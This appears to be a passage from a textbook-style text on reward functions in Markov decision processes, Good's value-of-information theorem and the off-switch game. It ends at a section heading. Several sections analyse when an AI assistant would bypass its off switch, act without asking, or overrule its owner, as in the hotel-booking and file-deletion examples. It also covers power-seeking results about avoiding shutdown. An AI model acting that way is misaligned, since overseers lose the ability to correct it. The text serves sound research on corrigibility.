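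We again use a Markov decision process, with a finite list of states (here, the robot's possible locations) and a finite list of actions. The agent starts in state s with probability β(s), and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. At each step the agent earns a reward r(s, a), and a reward that comes t steps later counts γ^t times as much, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. We call r a *Markov reward* because it depends only on the current state and action.

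*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) distinguishes policies that can depend on the whole history from simpler, *memoryless* policies, which depend only on the current state. Memoryless policies can still randomize. The simplest are deterministic and always take the same action in the same state.

### Occupancy frequencies

An agent's *occupancy frequency* f(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with an action taken t steps from the start weighted by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the robot starts in room A of a two-room building, can stay or move at each step, and has γ = 1/2. It can behave in three ways without randomizing.

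| Behaviour | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remain in A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to B and remain there | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep switching | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A policy's value is the sum of f(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions. If moving earns 1 and staying earns nothing, the three behaviours have values 0, 1 and 2. The value is linear in the reward function and in the frequencies f(s, a), each with the other held fixed.

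The frequencies of any policy satisfy a balance equation for each state s′:

Σ f(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) f(s, a),

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over states and actions. The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side counts starts there and arrivals from elsewhere. Conversely, any nonnegative numbers that satisfy these equations are the frequencies of some memoryless policy. In each state, that policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to f(s, a).

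The achievable frequencies therefore form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides. The agent gains nothing from remembering its past in this setting, because the frequencies of policies that use the whole history satisfy the same equations. For each such policy, some memoryless policy has the same frequencies and so the same value under every Markov reward.

### Why uniquely optimal policies sit at corners

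Like any mixture, a policy whose frequencies are an average of two other policies' frequencies can't be uniquely optimal. The frequencies of a uniquely optimal policy must therefore lie at a corner of the polytope, a point that is not an average of other points in it. Conversely, every corner is uniquely optimal for some reward function.

The corners of the polytope are the frequencies of deterministic policies. For the robot, the polytope is a triangle with the three behaviours in the table at its corners, so each behaviour can be uniquely optimal if the reward may depend on both the room and the action.

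If the reward can depend only on the room, a policy's value depends only on how often the robot is in each room. The totals for rooms A and B are (2, 0) for remaining in A, (1, 1) for going to B and (4/3, 2/3) for switching. These three points lie on a straight line, with switching between the other two, so switching is never uniquely optimal and is optimal only if the two rooms are equally good.

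*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls these totals visit distributions. The paper calls a visit distribution non-dominated if, for some reward function on states and some discount factor, it is strictly better than every other one available from the same starting state. In one of its examples, an agent can go to either of two linked states and stay there. Alternating between the two is dominated for the reason just given.

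Turner and colleagues use this idea to study which options optimal agents try to keep. Suppose each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one room expects an average reward of 1/2 per step, while an agent that can settle in either of two rooms expects 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Turner and colleagues prove that in worlds with certain symmetries, including many where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. Their results are about optimal policies, and they caution that training an agent with a reward function does not ensure that it will pursue that reward in new situations.

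Corners also determine how many policies an agent needs to prepare. Suppose an owner announces the reward just before a robot acts, and the robot must then choose from a library of complete policies. Yang (2026), in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*, proves that the smallest library that always contains an optimal policy has one policy for each corner. In the paper's example, a dispatcher has four loading bays and judges routes on two criteria. The achievable scores have corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), so the library needs four policies. If the dispatcher can instead plan the rest of the route after the announcement, reserving two suitable bays is enough. Another bay gives access to a route that scores (1, 2), but this point lies midway between two corners, so one of those corners is always at least as good.

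### The rewards that make a policy optimal

So far we have started with the policies and looked for corners. It is also possible to fix one policy and describe every reward function that makes it optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives such a condition for a deterministic policy π when the reward depends only on the state. If R is the list of rewards for the states, the list of values under π is V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix and P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. The policy is optimal from every state if no other action leads to a better next state on average:

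(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where P_a is the matrix for always taking a, and the inequality holds for each state.

Suppose room A is worth x per step and room B is worth y. If the robot keeps switching rooms, its value is (4x + 2y)/3 starting from A and (2x + 4y)/3 starting from B. Moving is the best choice in A only if B's value is at least as high as A's, which requires y ≥ x. By the same reasoning, moving is the best choice in B only if x ≥ y. Switching is therefore optimal only when x = y. Going to B and staying there is optimal whenever y ≥ x.

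For rewards that depend on actions too, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use a closely related condition. We can restate it as a recipe for constructing all the rewards that make a policy optimal. Choose any value V(s) for each state and any loss c(s, a) ≥ 0 for each action, with a loss of zero for the actions the policy takes, and set

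r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) − c(s, a).

With S states and A actions, a deterministic policy leaves S values and S(A − 1) losses free, or SA numbers in total. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives the same count for an expert who acts optimally, but only S for two standard models of experts who sometimes choose worse actions. In those models, the expert chooses an action less often when its loss is larger, so the losses can be inferred from how often the expert makes each mistake, and only the values remain free.

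Some rewards in this set are useless, such as constant ones. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell therefore look within the set for a reward that also maximizes certain desirable properties.

### Testing a policy against an allowed set of rewards

Suppose the owner has answered some questions, and each answer gives a linear inequality that her reward function must satisfy. To find out whether a policy with frequencies f is optimal for any reward that remains possible, we can search for a reward function r and state values V that minimize

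Σ β(s) V(s) − Σ f(s, a) r(s, a),

subject to two conditions:

- V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) for every state s and action a.
- r satisfies all of the owner's inequalities.

The first condition ensures that V(s) is at least the value of the best policy starting from s. For a fixed r, the minimum is therefore the policy's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for that reward. If the minimum over all allowed rewards is zero, the policy is optimal for at least one of them. The problem is a linear program because the objective and constraints are linear in r and V.

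Suppose the robot's owner values room A at x per step and room B at y, where both are between 0 and 1 and x is at least 0.3 more than y. The robot's regret for switching is 2(x − y)/3, so the program's minimum is 0.2. Staying in A is therefore better than switching by at least 0.2 under every allowed reward.

Suppose the set of allowed rewards is closed, bounded and convex (so that it contains every average of its members). Then any policy that is optimal for no allowed reward is strictly dominated by a single memoryless policy, possibly a randomized one, that does better for every allowed reward. As in the proof of the Wald–Pearce lemma, the proof uses the minimax theorem to exchange the order in which the reward and the better policy are chosen.

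### Finding all the nondominated policies

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in the allowed set. Unlike Turner and colleagues, they include policies that tie for optimal, so every policy is nondominated if the set includes a constant reward. However, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that, for the kinds of reward maximization it considers, the optimal policy is unique in all environments except a set of measure zero.

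Regan and Boutilier use nondominated policies to find the minimax regret policy, which is the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. In the worst case, an adversary would respond to the agent's policy by picking the allowed reward that gives it the most regret. The best policy under that reward is always nondominated, so the adversary only needs to consider nondominated policies.

Their algorithm, πWitness, starts with an optimal policy for an arbitrary allowed reward and then builds up a list:

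1. Take a policy from the list and change it slightly, so that the agent takes a different action once at the start, in one state, and then follows the policy as before.
2. Use a linear program to look for an allowed reward under which the changed policy is better than every policy on the list.
3. If there is such a reward, find an optimal policy for it and add that to the list.

The algorithm stops when no such change to any listed policy yields a new reward. The list then contains an optimal policy for every allowed reward. If it didn't, the best listed policy for some allowed reward would not be optimal for that reward. Some one-time change of action would improve that policy, and the second step would have found it. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of policies found, but that number can be very large.

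In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, the number of nondominated policies depended much more on the complexity of the reward than on the number of states. When the reward was a sum of terms for two attributes of the state, the average rose only from 3.5 with 4 states to 11.3 with 64. They then kept 64 states and varied the number of attributes, using 20 random problems for each number.

| Attributes that affect the reward | Average number of policies found | Average running time |
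|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 second |
| 2 | 10.2 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

When each state-action pair could have its own reward, even some worlds with at most seven states and five actions had more than 1,000 nondominated policies.

A small part of the list is often enough. If using a partial list loses at most ε in value for every allowed reward, the policy computed from it has a worst-case regret within 2ε of the minimum. With three attributes and 256 states, the error in the computed minimax regret fell below 2% once the list had about 500 policies, which πWitness found in under two hours on average. With this list prepared in advance, computing a minimax regret policy took less than half a second, fast enough to use while questioning an owner about her preferences.

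### Matching a coin

In the two-room example, a policy stopped being uniquely optimal when the reward could no longer depend on the action. The same can happen when the reward may depend on the action but not on what the agent saw before choosing it. Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then chooses action a or b. It can match the coin by choosing a after heads and b after tails, do the opposite, or ignore the coin.

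Suppose the reward depends only on the action, so that always choosing a is worth x and always choosing b is worth y. Matching is then worth (x + y)/2, which ties with the better constant policy when x = y and is worse otherwise. If there is any penalty for looking at the coin, matching is never optimal.

Now suppose the reward can also depend on the coin. If the agent gets 1 for matching the coin (a after heads, b after tails) and 0 otherwise, then matching has an expected reward of 1, each constant policy has 1/2, and doing the opposite has 0. In general, matching is uniquely optimal exactly when a is better than b after heads and b is better than a after tails.

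| Policy | Heads, a | Heads, b | Tails, a | Tails, b | Total for a | Total for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Do the opposite | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always b | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The first four columns give the full occupancy frequencies, and the four policies are the corners of a square. The last two columns give only the totals for each action, which are all that matter when the reward doesn't depend on the coin. With only these totals, the square becomes a line segment with matching at its midpoint.

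An observer who assumes that rewards depend only on actions will conclude that an agent who matches her action to the coin is indifferent between a and b. If he assumes that rewards can also depend on the coin, he can conclude from the same behaviour that she cares about matching it.

The same choice arises when we limit rewards to outcomes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls a reward function consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome and not on how the outcome came about. In the paper's example of a coding agent, an outcome is a series of future observations, including prompts, data and test logs. A consequentialist reward can still distinguish between many policies if outcomes are this detailed. If the outcome of the coin game includes both the coin and the action, a consequentialist reward can make matching uniquely optimal.

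### Sets of policies that no Markov reward picks out

Even a reward that depends on both the coin and the action can't express every preference. Suppose the designer wants the agent to use each action after exactly one side of the coin and doesn't care which. The acceptable policies are matching and doing the opposite. Between them, these two policies take each action once after heads and once after tails, and so do the two constant policies. The two pairs therefore have the same total value under any reward. If matching and doing the opposite are both optimal, the constant policies must be optimal too.

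Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give this example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* for an agent that acts in two states in turn. They compare it to the "exclusive or" of logic, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. They explain in their proof that a Markov reward can't make the best action in one state depend on which of the optimal actions the agent takes in the other. Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't change this.

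According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward exactly when it contains all the policies, and only those, that choose from a fixed nonempty list of permitted actions in each state. In the coin game, there are three possible lists for each side of the coin, so 9 of the 15 nonempty sets of deterministic policies can be the optimal set. With four states and three actions, if the agent visits every state whatever it does, only 2,401 of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets can be.

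The rule also excludes "always move in the same direction" in a grid, because if each direction is permitted in every square, the agent may also change direction. An even mixture of rock, paper and scissors cannot be the only optimal policy under the rule, because each pure choice would also be optimal.

Abel and colleagues show that some sets of acceptable policies become expressible if the designer requires only that these policies be better than all the others, not that they also be equally good. For example, if she wants to exclude only the policy of always choosing b, she can give a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b. Always choosing a is then worth 1, matching and doing the opposite are each worth 1/2, and always choosing b is worth 0. This doesn't help in the exclusive-or case, because the values of the two pairs of policies must still have equal sums, so both policies in one pair can't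 be better than both in the other.

Abel and colleagues use a linear program to find a suitable reward when one exists. The program requires all the acceptable policies to have the same value, and it maximises the margin between this value and that of each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. Checking only these neighbours is enough, because we can improve any suboptimal policy one state at a time until it is optimal, and the path from an unacceptable policy to an optimal one must pass through a neighbour. The team tested random sets of policies in small worlds, with 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets were not expressible, and the share that were expressible fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

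Rewards that depend on history can express more. In Abel and colleagues' example, the agent acts in both states during one run, so the designer could reward it when its second action differs from its first. This doesn't work in the coin game, because the agent acts only once in each run, and no record of that run can show what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. The designer could also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional Markov reward that characterizes it. In the coin game, the designer could count how often the agent uses a and how often it uses b, and require an expected score of at least 1/2 on each count. Among the deterministic policies, only matching and doing the opposite would meet both requirements.

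### Maximizing the average reward

We can now return to the programmer who does not know what the robot's owner wants. Suppose she gives each possible reward function r a probability p(r). If the robot learns nothing about the reward, its frequencies f are the same whichever reward is correct, so the policy's expected value is

Σ p(r) Σ f(s, a) r(s, a) = Σ f(s, a) r̄(s, a),

where r̄(s, a) = Σ p(r) r(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s. The best policy under uncertainty is therefore the best policy for the average reward function, and the programmer can find it by solving one ordinary planning problem.

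Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proved this in a 2007 paper on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Their method starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it after watching an expert. Skalse and colleagues note that this update relies on the assumption that the expert chooses better actions more often. The agent then plans with the average reward under the updated belief.

The resulting policy need not be optimal for any of the rewards the programmer considers possible. Suppose the robot must settle in room A, room B or the hall, and the programmer thinks two cases are equally likely. In the first, the owner's reward per step is 4 in room A, 0 in room B and 3 in the hall. In the second, the rewards for the two rooms are swapped. The average reward is 2 for each room and 3 for the hall, so the robot should settle in the hall, even though room A is better in the first case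 and room B is better in the second. The hall corresponds to the option in the sealed box example that paid 3 for either colour.

If the set of allowed rewards contains every average of its members, a policy is optimal under some belief about the rewards exactly when it is optimal for some single reward in the set. Uncertainty about the reward therefore makes no additional policies optimal. An observer who sees the robot settle in the hall can't tell whether its programmer was uncertain or knew that the owner liked the hall best.

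As in the example of the walker packing for her sister, the best choice depends on the scale of each reward function. If we multiply the second list of rewards by 4, the averages become 2, 8 and 7.5, and the robot should settle in room B. Adding a constant to only one list doesn't change the best choice, because it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount.

The derivation also requires f to be the same for every possible reward, which is no longer true if the agent can find out which reward is right and change its behaviour accordingly. The derivation can also fail if the transitions are uncertain as well as the rewards. Suppose a lever takes the robot to whichever of two rooms its owner likes, and that room is worth 1 per step while the other is worth nothing. Pulling the lever is worth 1 per step once the robot arrives, but if we averaged the transitions and the rewards separately,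 each room would seem to be worth 1/2, and so would pulling the lever. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) considers problems of this kind, in which the possible worlds may differ in their transitions, rewards and starting states, and compares policies by their worst-case regret instead of averaging.

Minimizing worst-case regret can also require randomizing. If the hall is closed, settling in room A or room B risks a regret of 4 per step, while tossing a coin to choose between them limits the expected regret to 2. Grand-Clément warns that randomized policies can be hard to justify to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical treatments. The coin toss is still optimal for the even average of the two possible rewards, under which it and both rooms are equally good. By the minimax theorem, any policy that minimizes worst-case regret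 over a closed, bounded and convex set of rewards is also optimal for some average reward.

A planner whose objective isn't linear in the reward can strictly prefer to randomize. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies an agent that draws several actions from the same policy and is scored on their total reward, with diminishing returns. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, each gives 1 for a different action, and the score is the square root of the total from two independent draws. Always choosing the same action scores √2 half the time, for an average of about 0.71. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 scores 1 with probability 1/2 and √2 with probability 1/4, for an average of about 0.85. The even mixture is the only optimal policy here, whereas no Markov reward could make it uniquely optimal for an agent that maximizes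 expected total reward.

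## Asking which reward is right before acting

The robot in the last case could plan with the average of the possible rewards because it would never find out which was right, but a decorator can find out what her client wants by telephoning him. The client wants a wall painted either green or blue, and she thinks the two equally likely. Painting it the right colour gives a reward of 1, painting it the wrong colour gives −2, and leaving it alone gives 0. Calling reduces her reward by 0.1, and the client will truthfully say which colour he wants.

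These numbers, except the charge for the call, come from the LessWrong post *why we want unbiased learning processes*. In a note at the end, Stuart Armstrong observes that a policy can be worse in expectation for every candidate reward and still be the right one.

Suppose we score the policy "call, then paint the colour he names" using only the reward function of a client who wants green. Half the time the decorator hears "green" and scores 1, and half the time she hears "blue" and scores −2. The average is −0.5, or −0.6 after subtracting 0.1 for the call. The policy also scores −0.6 under the reward function of a client who wants blue, and under every fixed average of the two functions. Leaving the wall alone scores 0 under all of them, so by this scoring it seems she shouldn't call.

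The score of −0.6 is wrong because it includes a case in which the client says one thing and we mark the result as if he wanted the other. That can't happen, since a client who wants green never says "blue". The score would be correct if he chose his answer by tossing a coin. To find the policy's real payoff vector, we have to take each possible fact separately and use both the answer and the reward that go with it.

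| Policy | Client wants green | Client wants blue |
|---|---|---|
| Paint it green | 1 | −2 |
| Paint it blue | −2 | 1 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Call, then paint as told | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Leaving the wall alone is now strictly dominated by calling the client, although it scored higher than calling under each reward function. If p is the probability that the client wants green, painting the wall green without calling is worth 3p − 2 and painting it blue is worth 1 − 3p. Calling is worth 0.9 whatever p is, so it is optimal when p lies between 1/30 and 29/30. At p = 0.9, painting the wall green without calling is worth only 0.7, so the decorator should still call.

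The mean-reward result doesn't apply here, because how often the decorator takes each action depends on the reward r. Her expected reward is

Σ p(r) Σ f_r(a) r(a),

where f_r(a) is the probability that she takes action a when r is correct. Replacing f_r and r by their averages loses the connection between them. In this example the connection is worth 1.5, the difference between 0.9 and −0.6.

When an agent can ask which reward is right before acting, uncertainty can justify policies that no single reward function would. A decorator who already knows the rewards for green and blue gains nothing from a call that lowers her reward by 0.1, so someone who tested the policy of calling first against one reward function at a time would reject it.

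### Good's theorem

If the call were free, the decorator could never lower her expected reward by making it. I. J. Good proved this in general in 1967. Let V(a, f) be the reward for action a when the fact is f, and suppose the agent will make exactly one of several possible observations e. Choosing now is worth

max over a of Σ p(f) V(a, f),

and choosing after the observation is worth

Σ p(e) [max over a of Σ p(f|e) V(a, f)].

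*If the observation is free, the second value is at least as high as the first. It is strictly higher unless some one action is optimal after every possible observation.*

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a proof that fits in a few lines. Multiply the probability of each answer by the expected reward for each action given that answer. For the decorator, with a free call and even odds, the results are:

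| Answer | Paint green | Paint blue | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green" | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| "Blue" | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

An agent who chooses now must pick one column, and her best total is 0. If she waits, she can pick the best entry in each row, for a total of 1. Picking the best entry in each row can never give a lower total than picking one column, because she could pick the same column in every row.

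The idea is older than Good's paper. Skyrms found a version in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to another in a neglected 1931 paper.

Asking can be worthwhile even if the answer is sometimes wrong. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth uses the same payoffs for a bet on one of two equally good horses, where a winning bet gains $1 and a losing bet loses $2. A free weather report tells the bettor which horse has a 3/4 chance of winning. Following it is worth 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4, compared with 0 for not betting. With these payoffs, following advice that is right with probability q is worth 3q − 2, so a call that reduces the decorator's payoff by 0.1 is worth making only if the client names the right colour at least 70% of the time.

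Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds when an experience shifts the agent's probabilities without teaching her a definite statement, provided she trusts the shift. Roughly, this means that if she supposes she will later give some claim a probability of 80%, she gives it 80% now on that supposition.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the options, their payoffs and the fact are the same before and after the observation. Skyrms gives an example from a film in which this assumption fails. Costello has to keep a match dry, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The assumption also excludes cases where an agent can influence the answer it gets, which Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study.

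The agent must also maximize expected utility in the standard way, and the unknown fact must be independent of her choice. Suppose the experimenter in Newcomb's problem offers a free look inside the closed box and says her predictions are just as accurate for people who look. An agent who treats her choice as evidence expects that she would take both boxes after looking, whatever she saw. Taking both would be evidence that the closed box is empty, so she refuses to look. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that free evidence is also not always worth having for agents without precise probabilities, under the plausible existing decision theories for such agents.

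Finally, the agent must expect with probability 1 that she will update by *conditionalization*, so that her new probabilities are her old ones given what she has learned, and that she will then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has good reason to refuse an experiment because his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows.

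### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would leave its off switch working. The robot aims to maximize a person's utility but doesn't know what its action is worth to her. It can act at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

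If acting is worth 1 or −2 with even odds, and the person knows which, she will allow only the good action.

| Robot's choice | Acting is worth 1 | Acting is worth −2 | Expected at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Deferring weakly dominates both alternatives. It is therefore optimal for every belief, and uniquely optimal for every belief that gives both cases a positive probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the same for any distribution of the action's value U. With a rational, informed person, the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best choice is the smaller of two numbers:

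- what the robot expects to lose if it never takes good actions, E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0);
- what it expects to lose if it never avoids bad ones, E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0).

In the table these are 0.5 and 1, so deferring is better by 0.5. The advantage is positive whenever the action might be good and might be bad, even if the robot is nearly sure that it is good. But the advantage may be very small. If the robot is 99% confident that acting is worth 1, it gains only 0.02 by deferring.

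The result depends on the robot treating the person's choice as information. If it thought she pressed the switch at random, deferring would be a mixture of acting and being off, so it could not be better than both. With even odds on both the switch and the action, deferring would be worth −0.25, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a robot that expects a lightning strike, which would shut it down without revealing whether its plan was good.

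"The Off-Switch Game" concludes that uncertainty about the objective gives a robot a reason to accept correction, and compares this reasoning to Good's theorem. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, so the conclusion is not a reason to make robots as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot readier to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

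In this model, the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself.

### When the person makes mistakes or asking has a price

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then has the payoff vector (1 − ε, −2ε). It no longer dominates acting at once, which yields 1 if the action is good, so the robot's choice depends on how likely it thinks the action is to be good. At even odds, it should defer if ε is below 1/3. If it is 90% sure that the action is good, it should defer only if ε is below about 18%, and if it is 99% sure, only if ε is below about 2%.

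Real people are probably more reliable when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by assuming that a person approves an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 1, she approves the good action in the table 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring to her is then worth about 0.25, which is half as much as deferring to a perfectly rational person, but it is still the best choice.

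If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that she approves an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. C is the event that she overrules the robot's own best guess. The first term multiplies how much her choice responds to U by how much the robot has left to learn. The second is the average loss from overruling if it had nothing to do with U. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

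Later work covers more kinds of error. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues no longer assume normally distributed beliefs or this form of irrationality, and find that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon consider several kinds of bounded rationality and again find that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. They also study the effect of charging for messages.

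Even when the person never errs, deferring is not always best if it lowers the payoff. If it lowers the payoff by 0.1, as the decorator's call did, its payoff vector is (0.9, −0.1), which dominates neither acting at once nor switching off. The robot should then act at once if its probability that the action is good is above 0.95, and switch itself off if that probability is below 0.1.

### When each side knows something the other does not

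In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues remove this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) and find that a robot may have reason to bypass a perfectly rational person, even though both want the same outcome.

In the paper's main example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The code is written for either an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant can see which. Only the user knows which system she is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

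| User's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A user with the old system should refuse, because running unknown code is worth −1 to her on average. A user with the new system should agree. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The user and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one. The user responds as before, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies. Running old code on the new system does little harm, while asking about old code would lead a user with the old system to refuse code that is worth 3 to her.

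If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she would run the code only when it matched her system. The assistant could then always defer, and the expected payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal whenever the assistant's observations add nothing to the user's. Similarly, if the user's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to defer.

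Between these extremes, giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less. In a second example, the system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| User's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version, the assistant should always ask, and she should agree only if she has version 2.0. The expected payoff is 6/6 = 1. If she can see the full version number, the assistant should ask only about type B and run type A without asking. She then refuses type B only on version 1.0, so they avoid the one disastrous combination and run the code in all the others, for an expected payoff of 8/6. If the assistant still asked every time, the expected payoff would be only 7/6.

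Good's theorem has a counterpart here. When both sides play optimally, more information never lowers their expected payoff, but the assistant may defer less often to achieve it. Garber and colleagues show that a user who ignores what the assistant's question tells her about the code may do worse with more information. Neth notes that Good himself gave a related warning in 1974, that his argument doesn't apply when one agent decides whether another should learn something before choosing.

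### Neth's objections

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) challenges the claim that uncertainty about human preferences will make machines defer. The first objection is that a machine may not value learning, because it may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem. Its designers might want it to give extra weight to the worst case or to work without precise probabilities, and either choice can make free information unattractive. The machine may also doubt that it will update correctly, since exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction.

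Suppose the bettor on the horses has such doubt and thinks that with probability δ she will muddle the weather report and back the wrong horse, a bet worth −5/4. Listening is then worth (1 − δ)/4 − 5δ/4, which is negative if δ is above 1/6, so she should refuse the free report. If the report were less informative, less doubt would be enough to make her refuse. For example, a δ of 1% would be enough if the report identified a horse with a 67% chance of winning.

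In the second objection, Neth grants all of Good's assumptions. A digital assistant is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. It believes that the booking's value to her is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If she always answered correctly, asking first would have an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if her answer is wrong with probability ε, perhaps because the line is noisy or she is deceiving herself, that value falls to 40.5 − 41ε. The assistant should therefore book without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2%.

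This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which gives the assistant a reason to hear the owner's answer but not to obey it. An agent that learns the answer can still choose freely, whereas one that defers has to do what the person says. At ε = 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing the owner's answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would make the booking even if she said no.

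One could reply that an assistant with good reason to think its owner has misspoken *should* overrule her. Neth accepts that this is rational from the assistant's point of view, but it looks acceptable to an outsider only if the assistant's prior is reasonable. The off-switch game was meant to save designers from having to specify exactly what people want. They may have gained little if they have to specify the right prior over what people want instead.

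Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that a robot may bypass a person who errs. The distinction between learning and deferring is the more important addition because it breaks the analogy with Good's theorem at any positive error rate. Neth concedes that a machine might still defer in nearly every case, but replies that a single failure could be irreversible and that nobody has shown failures to be rare. The hotel example doesn't settle how common failures would be, because it uses a fixed error rate and people may well make fewer mistakes about a catastrophe than about a hotel.

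### A reward that no observation can reveal

The decorator's client knew which colour he wanted, but sometimes the agent has to find out by experiment, and the experiment itself may reduce the reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to see how the paperclips are turning out, but doing so ruins them, so it must check only occasionally.

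Kosoy proposes attaching rewards only to differences that some experiment could detect. For any such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it. If the reward may also depend on the agent's past actions and observations, then for any policy there is again a reward that makes it optimal.

Without this restriction, a problem can be impossible to learn even when nothing irreversible can happen. In Kosoy's example, an agent chooses one of two actions at every step and always makes the same observation. The starting state is worth 1/2. After that, one action always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

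With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the right action is worth 9.5 and always taking the wrong one is worth 0.5. Each step after the first is worth 1 under one of the two possible facts and 0 under the other, so the two entries of every policy's payoff vector add up to 10. No policy dominates any other, and at even odds they are all worth 5. Knowing the right action from the start would add 4.5, but the agent can't learn it from any experiment, because its belief stays the same however many steps it takes. Asking therefore has no value, and giving up 0.1 of reward for one more look at the same observation, if the agent could do so, would be strictly dominated by carrying on without it.

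## An agent that can influence which reward it learns

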